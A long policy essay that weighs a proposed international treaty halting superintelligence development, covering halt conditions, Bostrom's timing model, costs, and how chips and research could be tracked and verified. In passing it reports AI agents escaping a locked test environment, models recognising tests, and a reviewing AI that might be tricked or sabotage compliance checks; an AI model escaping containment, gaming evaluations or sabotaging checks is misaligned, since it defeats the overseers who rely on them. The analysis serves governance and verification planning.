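PauseAI's threshold is about 20 times higher than MIRI's when converted to FLOP. The institution it proposes is more democratic, which would probably make it slower to set up and change.

ControlAI relies more on banning particular abilities. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its proposal for the national level, would prohibit AI that can automate AI research or hack, and would require companies to show that a system won't use forbidden abilities before they run it. This targets the danger more directly, but if MIRI is right about how poorly anyone understands these systems, no company could honestly show that. The ban might also cover models already in use, since some of them are very good at hacking.

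When ControlAI presented *A Narrow Path* on an online forum, one commenter had a similar objection to the ban on AI that improves other AI, and thought it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the ban applied only to systems "found via mathematical optimization", which excludes ordinary software written by people. Another commenter pointed out that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

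Limits on computing power are the most common approach. Miotti had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposes a ban on developing AI using more than a set amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends strict oversight above a compute threshold instead of a ban.

### When the halt would end

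MIRI's agreement has no end date, and its fifteen articles set no conditions for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions separately. Alignment researchers might need to show, over several years, that they can solve the problems they set themselves, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

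The council would have to agree unanimously to lift the halt, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still have no lawful way to resume work on superintelligence, and the other countries could use force if it tried.

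MIRI plans for the halt to last decades, partly because alignment is difficult. Scher and colleagues think that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would need years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a halt of this kind could easily become permanent. If a single country stops, its rivals eventually catch up and the pause expires. A well-enforced global ban has no such limit, since it stops development everywhere. Waiting a little longer might also always look better, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if the people in charge don't procrastinate like this, they will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have time to wait, and younger people will have replaced them before that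 time runs out.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence could help humanity reach it safely. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, which indicates roughly how long the halt might last.

To end the halt, researchers are supposed to show that they can align superintelligence, but the halt would stop anyone from building the systems that would provide the best evidence. Bostrom expects alignment research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and would therefore move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. MIRI wants to stop before that point because such a system may already be too dangerous to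 study. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment this summer, which makes it optimistic to assume that a much more capable system would stay contained while people examined it.

If the halt began now, researchers could still spend years studying the models of late 2026, which Amodei considers far more valuable than those of 2023. But the cap on post-training would hinder them, since much of alignment research consists of training models to behave differently. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and could usefully extend them to supervised alignment experiments.

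That would make it easier to meet the conditions, but somebody would still have to decide when they had been met. One option is to make governments renew the halt at fixed intervals. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members did not extend it indefinitely until 1995. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, but the halt continues whatever the conference concludes. A renewal vote would provide a real exit, but one reluctant government could let the halt lapse before anyone had solved anything. Governments that fear a premature end more than a permanent ban will prefer MIRI's version, which is what concerns Bostrom.

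### The lives a delay might cost

The benefits countries give up under a halt affect whether it can be enforced, as well as whether it is worth having. In the two-country example, the less a mutual halt was worth to each country, the better inspections had to be to deter cheating. The exceptions for medicine and cars preserve some of those benefits, so they also help make the treaty enforceable.

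Bostrom's main objection is that about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected number of years is 1,400(1 − *x*), which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, but even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk could be as high as 33%.

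Since the real choice is usually about *when* to build it, Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if the risk falls over time. Suppose that the risk of killing everyone starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and that the yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance at

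*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at zero if that comes out negative. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 31 | 15 | 4.8 |

If progress is very slow, launching at once is usually better because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow. MIRI roughly believes both, so someone who shared its pessimism and accepted Bostrom's model would want to wait for decades.

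The model is much harder to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' claim that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. At that level of risk, launching immediately is the best choice in the model unless safety research is moving very fast. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

Most people would recoil from that number, and for good reasons. The model counts only the lives of people who exist now, so extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. It gives no weight to future generations or to the end of everything humanity has built. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk but left that for later. In 2003, he found that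 if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

The model also assumes that a life's value is proportional to its length, but few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die today. Bostrom tests one version with a moderate aversion to such gambles and another in which people care less about the distant future. The optimal wait is somewhat longer in both.

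The burden of a delay would fall mostly on the old and the sick. An 85-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a much higher risk than a healthy teenager, and a government that prioritizes the worst-off would have a reason to move faster. But age alone doesn't determine how someone sees the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65.

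Medical research could continue during a halt, using today's AI and new specialised models for drug discovery. If these worked well, far fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom gives an example in which age-related decline is expected to slow by 90% within five years without AGI. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years at current rates. The example is optimistic, but it gives advocates of a halt a strong reason to allow broad medical exceptions.

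### Money, and who falls behind

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets. Data centres built to train new models could run existing ones instead, so the chips would keep some of their value, but investors who had paid for them in the hope of much better AI would still lose a lot of money. Chipmakers, after years of very rapid growth, might have to rely on selling replacements and on modest expansion. If the American government seized chips in order to move them, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. It's less clear whether anyone would compensate companies whose business plans the halt made illegal.

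Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, so that they fight harder over existing resources. A serious recession might also turn voters against the halt. MIRI's answer is essentially that the world can recover from a recession but not from human extinction. This is a good answer if the risk is anywhere near what MIRI thinks, but it gives governments little help in deciding how to share the losses.

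Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback, but in some ways the halt would preserve that lead. American companies could keep using the most capable models in the world, while Chinese companies could not train equivalents or do much to improve the models they had. The restrictions on chip research would also make it harder for China to catch up in manufacturing. Beijing may therefore see this part of the agreement as a bigger drawback than Washington does.

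### A jump when the halt ends

If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training is halted, developers could make years of progress almost at once when the halt ends. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because nobody would have had time to get used to the systems in between. In an extreme case, the halt might last until superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then nobody could control it.

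This is a serious objection to a pause that only limits training. If computing capacity tripled every year during a five-year pause, developers would have 243 times as much at the end. MIRI's agreement avoids most of this problem by restricting research on algorithms and chips and allowing the council to limit chip production. If production limits held growth to 10% a year, capacity would rise less than sevenfold in 20 years, about as much as it now rises in under two years.

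Some jump would remain, because the draft leaves existing chips in place. If the halt ended overnight, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. Researchers might also have saved up ideas they hadn't been allowed to test. The council could reduce the danger by raising the training cap gradually. If it doubled the cap every year, for instance, the cap would take about nine years to rise from 10^24 FLOP to the scale of Grok 4, which would leave time to study each generation of models. But this requires the treaty to survive until the end, and if it collapsed in a crisis, everyone would start training at once.

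### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A halt would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect data centres, approve training runs and monitor some researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. Bostrom fears that a strong global enforcement system might lead to some form of worldwide totalitarianism.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. They propose to limit abuse of the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and requiring several countries to share control.

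The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship should persuade people who expect alignment to succeed. It is an odd argument for MIRI to rely on, because MIRI's main claim is that nobody would control a superintelligence. The comparison also has little bearing on milder alternatives, such as licensing, that might prevent a private monopoly with less surveillance.

How much power a halt gives governments depends largely on what they have to monitor. Monitoring a few thousand large data centres would hardly affect most people's freedom, but monitoring personal computers would affect nearly everyone, and Scher and colleagues call that "certainly not morally desirable". They support research restrictions partly to avoid it, since better algorithms would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. They would accept close supervision of a fairly small number of researchers to avoid supervising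 everybody else.

Military AI may be the hardest case. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the most dangerous work into secret programmes, where AI would be easier to use for repression or a coup. Bostrom thinks an international agreement with effective verification might avoid this. MIRI's draft covers military data centres, but it allows inspectors less access to sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on this limit, but the people best placed to misuse powerful AI would then face the least scrutiny.

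## Can the world's AI chips be found and monitored?

The limits in MIRI's draft treaty work only if inspectors can find nearly all of the world's AI chips and check what people do with them. Advocates of a halt think this is possible because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. If that stopped being true, governments would have no good way of knowing whether others were keeping the treaty.

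The supply chain has several bottlenecks besides Nvidia's designs and ASML's machines. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements. In a 2025 talk on an early version of MIRI's treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher guessed that about three factories make nearly all the processors. The finished chips are also concentrated, with about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

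China is building its own supply chain, though, which weakens the advocates' assumption. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the company is also developing its own memory, which would remove one foreign bottleneck. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei had moved the training version forward by nine months but couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

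China still produces few AI chips compared with the US. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s (recent chips considerably more powerful than the H100) in 2026, or roughly 1–2% of American production. SemiAnalysis has expected Huawei to make millions of chips in a year, which is closer to those estimates than it looks. If Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, as the Hudson Institute says, a million Huawei chips are equivalent to only 125,000 to 200,000 B300s.

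The 1–2% would hardly matter in a race, but it matters much more for a halt because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. Even 62,000 B300s would fill six clusters of 10,000 chips each. Inspectors would need Beijing's consent to count Chinese-made chips at the factory, so every year of production before an agreement adds chips that outsiders can't reliably count.

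### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would start by requiring owners to declare their clusters. It would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, and send inspectors wherever the two didn't match. Other governments would then have to check whether it had done this honestly, using satellite images, electricity data, spies, informants and inspections of their own.

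Large sites are easy to find because a single H100 uses about as much power as an average American home. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because few buildings of that size need so much cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

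The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single study, which used a computer program to classify satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. They would also have a manageable number of large sites to check, since a 2023 estimate put the worldwide total above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. The same estimate put the total above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power a 100-chip cluster uses, at 10,000 to 30,000.

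Sales records are more useful for small clusters, because a chip has a buyer even if the building that houses it looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, so a chip's owner is often known when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

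The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Governments can demand records that Epoch could never see, so they could plausibly improve on the public figures, but nobody has tried this.

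Smuggling is a good reason for caution about whether the world's AI chips can be found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Very little of this shows up in trade records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is confident in its estimate of China's total only to within a factor of ten.

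Chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could find many of them through its police and tax records if it wanted to comply with a halt. Most of the domestic methods likewise work well against companies and individuals who cheat their own government. If the government itself is cheating, other countries have to rely on what they can find out independently.

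Even willing governments would need time to register their chips. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by about day 100. They expect clusters of 16 to take until the second year, although their draft agreement gives countries only 120 days to register them. For the first year, inspectors would therefore monitor most of the world's chips but not most of its small clusters.

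### Tracking new chips and checking their use

Tracking new chips is probably the easiest part. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated missile factories for up to thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray the vehicles that left.

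Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a government to build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are so large and complex, and they expect that to remain true in the coming years. If so, a secret project would have to rely on the chips it had hidden at the start. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink, although a government with no replacements would have good reason to keep old chips running.

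Inspectors then have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could immediately use fairly ordinary methods, such as staying on site, installing tamper-proof cameras, and measuring power use and network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also visiting buildings during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

More sophisticated methods are at various stages of research:

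- **Slow connections.** Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors limited the connections between groups of chips, people could still run models but would find large training runs very inefficient. This could fail if researchers get better at training over slow connections.
- **Rerunning work.** The operator records what its chips did, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces on other chips to see if the results match. If 5% of the pieces were false, checking 60 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time. The method can't reveal anything about chips that the operator never declared.
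- **Controls built into chips.** A chip could report its own workload, or stop working if the international authority withdrew permission. The difficulty is that its owner may be a government with excellent engineers and unlimited physical access.

Built-in controls would be the least intrusive option, because inspectors wouldn't need to live at every data centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state that feared getting caught. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate came out. Installing the controls would take longer still. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring equipment for its plan would take one to two years to get ready.

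Until then, the most reliable check is to switch the chips off. Under MIRI's draft, operators would have to do this wherever inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden work, and inspectors would verify that the chips stayed off. So governments could already verify a halt at declared sites, but they might have to shut down many of the data centres that run today's chatbots. The promise that people could keep using existing AI depends partly on unfinished technology.

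### What hidden chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. If a training run uses half of that capacity, 16 chips together perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about two weeks. They would need about four years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues' figures of one week and two years assume an 8-bit format, which H100s process twice as fast.

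The times fall in proportion as the number of chips grows:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chance of discovery from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Very low without informants or sales records |
| 160 | 35 hours | 5 months | Very low without informants or sales records |
| 1,600 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | Uncertain, since satellite images may not be enough |
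| 16,000 | 21 minutes | 35 hours | High, unless someone has deliberately concealed the site |

The 16-chip limit leaves a comfortable margin against someone with 16 chips, but almost none against someone who has hidden 1,600. Clusters of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips are the most troublesome, because they could exceed the training cap within days or weeks and analysts might not recognise them on satellite images.

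A developer could break the cap and still be very far from building superintelligence. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which was not superintelligent, took 5×10^26 FLOP to train. 1,600 H100s would need about 20 years to match that. MIRI deliberately set its cap low, so a small violation would be a serious breach of the treaty but not necessarily an emergency.

### How large a secret project could get

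If a government actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can confidently rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Their very rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number that might remain unaccounted for.

The 1.5% of chips that would go missing under Plan A falls between these figures. Out of 20.2 million chips, that is about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100, they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in under six weeks. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a government would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage with the missing chips.

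The two results are compatible. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips for Google's AI systems with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. Even with chips supplied on that scale, no company has built superintelligence yet. A secret project would have to build it with far fewer chips, no new supply, and no help from the rest of the field.

But the estimate of a decade depends heavily on what the project starts with. A team that had to invent better algorithms by itself might well need that long, but one that started with a copy of an AI already very good at AI research might need much less. The missing 1.5% would also be more chips if the agreement came later, because the amount of computing power chipmakers sell is growing about 2.5-fold each year. If the world had five times as many chips by then, 1.5% would be 1.5 million.

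Nobody has a good public estimate of how long a secret AI project could stay hidden. A large one would need builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the project might leave a substantial money trail. The risk of exposure grows over time, so whether a project is caught depends as much on how quickly it finishes as on how skilled the inspectors are.

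In the two-country example, a halt held if the chance of catching a cheat in time was at least 20–33%, depending on how dangerous governments thought superintelligence was. If a secret project takes ten years, inspectors can reach 33% with a 4% chance of finding it in any given year. If it takes one year, they need a 33% chance in that year. Present methods could plausibly achieve 4% a year, but it is much less clear that they could achieve 33% in one year against a determined government.

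### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can find

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This shows that continuous monitoring on this scale is practical. Similarly, inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that countries declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

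Both systems have done much worse at finding what governments didn't declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared its stocks, but inspectors later found gaps in the declaration.

Nuclear inspectors have since learned to find traces of enriched uranium by swabbing surfaces, even after a government has tried to clean them up. Chips leave no comparable trace. A data centre that was used for a forbidden training run last month contains the same chips as one that was used to answer customers' questions. However, the supply of chips should be easier to control, because chips such as the H100 have to be manufactured, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground.

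*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because accusing another government is politically risky and finding nothing would be embarrassing. MIRI borrowed the idea for its draft but let the United States and China block inspections at home, the two countries where a secret project would be most dangerous. The draft would be considerably stronger if, like the chemical treaty, it gave no country the right to refuse.

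### Whether it is still enough to control training

MIRI designed these checks mainly to stop people from training new models, but it accepts that governments would also have to control the running of models once AI could substantially automate AI research.

By December 2026 AI is close to doing a substantial share of AI research, though much depends on what counts as substantial. AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it already speeds up research there, possibly by a lot. That probably meets MIRI's own standard for concern, at least for the strongest models inside the leading companies. A treaty would also take time to negotiate, and Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time one comes into force. A halt drafted now should therefore cover the running of models.

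This makes the 16-chip limit look much less safe. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights if each weight takes up one byte. An unmonitored cluster within the legal limit could therefore run a very large model, even though it would need years to train one. One copy might not achieve much, but 1,600 hidden chips could run a hundred copies continuously.

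The people running the cluster would still need the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model, but the most capable models belong to American companies that keep the weights private. A secret American project could keep copies, while a Chinese one might have to steal them. Protecting the weights from theft would therefore become part of verifying the halt, and China would want evidence that no American agency had kept a copy.

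Declared data centres would need different checks too. Slow connections between chips can prevent large training runs, but they would hardly interfere with a thousand copies of a model doing research separately, so inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. Scher lists two ways to do this: inspectors could screen the models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research, or they could restrict chips to running approved models.

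Screening would require software to check an enormous number of private and commercial conversations, though it could be set to report only suspected violations. The software would also have to recognise AI research disguised as ordinary programming, and it would have less evidence to examine as models do more of their reasoning out of view.

A list of approved models would intrude less on people's privacy. Governments could leave out any model good enough at AI research to be dangerous, and inspectors would only have to check which model was running. But the excluded models would probably include the best ones for programming, science and much other work. A halt that began now might take away AI that people already use every day, and each new generation of models released before a halt would add to what people would lose.

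## Can a ban on AI research be checked?

Limits on chips would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed to train a given model. At that rate, after five years a run at their 10^24 FLOP cap would match one that takes about 2.4×10^26 FLOP today, 243 times the cap. Training runs would also become easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and about 1,000 in 2024. Satellite images may miss a site with 1,000 chips, so two years of research could be enough to hide a project from them.

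Some savings come all at once, as the transformer's 7.2-fold saving did. After another discovery of that size, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could match a 10^24 FLOP run in under seven months instead of four years, and inspectors might get no warning. (The 7.2 shouldn't simply be multiplied by the 243 from five years of steady progress, because the threefold average already includes the transformer.)

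### How uncertain the numbers are

Both figures come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard texts. The computing needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, slightly less than threefold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so five years of progress could reduce the computing needed by anywhere from 18-fold to about 10,000-fold. The interval for the transformer is also wide, from 3.3-fold to 46-fold.

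Newer work hasn't narrowed this range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a 3.2-fold annual fall in the cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is close to the earlier estimate, but it measures something different. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest figure is in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

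The choice of figure matters a lot for a treaty. Sixteen H100s can do about 2.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, roughly a two-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The last column below shows how long research would take, counting from 2025, to close that gap.

| Yearly saving | What a 10^24 FLOP run would match after five years | Years until 16 H100s could match Grok 4 with a year of training |
|---|---|---|
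| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 10^25 FLOP | 16 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.4×10^26 FLOP | 7 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10^29 FLOP | 3 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 8×10^32 FLOP | 2 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach counts only better algorithms, while Epoch AI's guess also includes better training data and post-training. MIRI's figure follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, and such a model can learn from the outputs of stronger ones. In an early case Epoch AI mentions, a small model kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the computing. I doubt a 60-fold rate would last long during a halt, since there would be no new frontier models to learn from.

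A cap on training would by itself slow algorithmic progress if most of that progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and this could help the advocates a lot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with older and newer methods. They could account for less than a 100-fold saving in training compute at small scale, whereas the trend found by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grew with the size of the training run, reaching about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. But Epoch AI points out that the study's savings at 10^23 FLOP are extrapolated from experiments no larger than 10^18.

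Threefold therefore seems a reasonable figure for algorithms alone, but it is probably too low for everything that makes models cheaper to train. A treaty couldn't safely set a schedule in advance for lowering its cap, so somebody would have to keep measuring the rate.

### Research on a few chips

Most new methods haven't needed much computing to discover, so a chip limit might not stop researchers from finding more. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on 8 H100s or fewer, and MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 without registering them. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat all the training in their paper in about an hour and a half.

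Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, and the failed ones may have used much more compute. Compute requirements are also growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s, which would make research easier to detect. But researchers with only 16 chips would presumably look for ideas they could test on that few.

### Where the line would run

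MIRI's draft restricts research that advances general-purpose AI or would undermine inspections, but not work on particular applications. It covers research on more efficient chips, partly because they use less electricity, so a data centre using them is easier to conceal. Officials could extend the ban beyond machine learning, for instance to AI modelled on the brain, if that began to seem like a route to superintelligence.

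The transformer shows how hard this line is to draw. Its inventors were working on machine translation, a particular application, so the draft would apparently have allowed their work. An official reading their proposal in 2016 would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT. Scher, whose June 2026 paper examines how governments could verify a research ban, acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

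Several hospitals, to take another example, might want to train a diagnostic model together without sharing patients' records. Each would train on its own data and send the others only its updates to the model. A secret project that had spread its chips over many buildings would need very similar methods.

Training data may be the hardest case. A publisher that writes better mathematics exercises for a tutoring program is working on an application, but the same exercises could improve a general model. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress. Scher thinks data improvements might need restricting too, perhaps by limiting how much of the data AI systems may generate, but doubts such improvements would be easy to define or detect.

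### Who would be watched, and how

Scher leaves open exactly what governments should prohibit, but lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban. The closest monitoring would apply to "high-risk" organisations and researchers, meaning those with the skills and resources to break the ban or whose permitted work resembles what it forbids. OpenAI and Anthropic would both qualify. They could keep selling access to existing models but would have to accept inspection.

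The number of people involved is fairly small. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors named in papers and announcements from six leading developers, and estimated that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and tens of millions of people may know the basics. They settle on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. Governments could track that many people, but doing so would require a large surveillance programme by peacetime standards.

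Inspectors would interview researchers about their work, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. They would also check what jobs, if any, former frontier researchers now had. Interviews reveal little if everyone lies well, and Scher notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as a reliable screening tool.

Scher considers whistleblowers, alongside ordinary intelligence work, probably the most effective way to find a hidden project, and using them needs no new technology. A secret project needs people who know about it, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. Governments could offer them anonymity, asylum for their families and money. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

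Scher thinks the strongest tools for checking organisations that have declared themselves are automatic. An AI system would read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't need to see the rest. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted the right code, that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI, and that the AI wasn't sabotaging the checks itself. Resident auditors, like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978, could help with some of these problems.

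Inspectors would also examine the training that the treaty permits. Each run could use only methods that researchers knew before the ban or that have no bearing on frontier AI. This is one of Scher's better ideas because it doesn't require anyone to catch the research. A team could discover something on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would find it in the code once the team used it on a large monitored cluster. The check fails only if the team has enough hidden chips to do the large run too.

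Other methods are much weaker. Several employees could regularly sign statements that their company was obeying the rules, which would cost almost nothing but wouldn't stop a capable cheat. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but models increasingly recognise tests, and people running a secret project wouldn't submit their model.

A ban could be useful even if some research continued. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, five years at 10% of the effort would bring only half a year's worth of progress, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 1.7-fold instead of 243-fold. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, it would fall about sixfold. In either case,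 the chip limits would last far longer. But these are averages, and one small group could still make a breakthrough as important as the transformer.

### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that progress depends on a limited number of skilled people. That assumption is much less safe now than when MIRI published its draft, because AI agents already do some of the research. In July, METR (2026) still thought it plausible that agents could solve textbook problems in AI training without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. If that remains true, improving those algorithms still requires skilled people.

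Once AI research no longer depends on human researchers, anyone with hidden chips and a copy of a good enough model can do it. Interviewing 50,000 researchers would reveal very little about what AI systems were discovering. The loss of whistleblowers might be even worse. A secret laboratory that once needed several hundred scientists might need only a dozen technicians, and it is much easier to find a dozen loyal people than several hundred.

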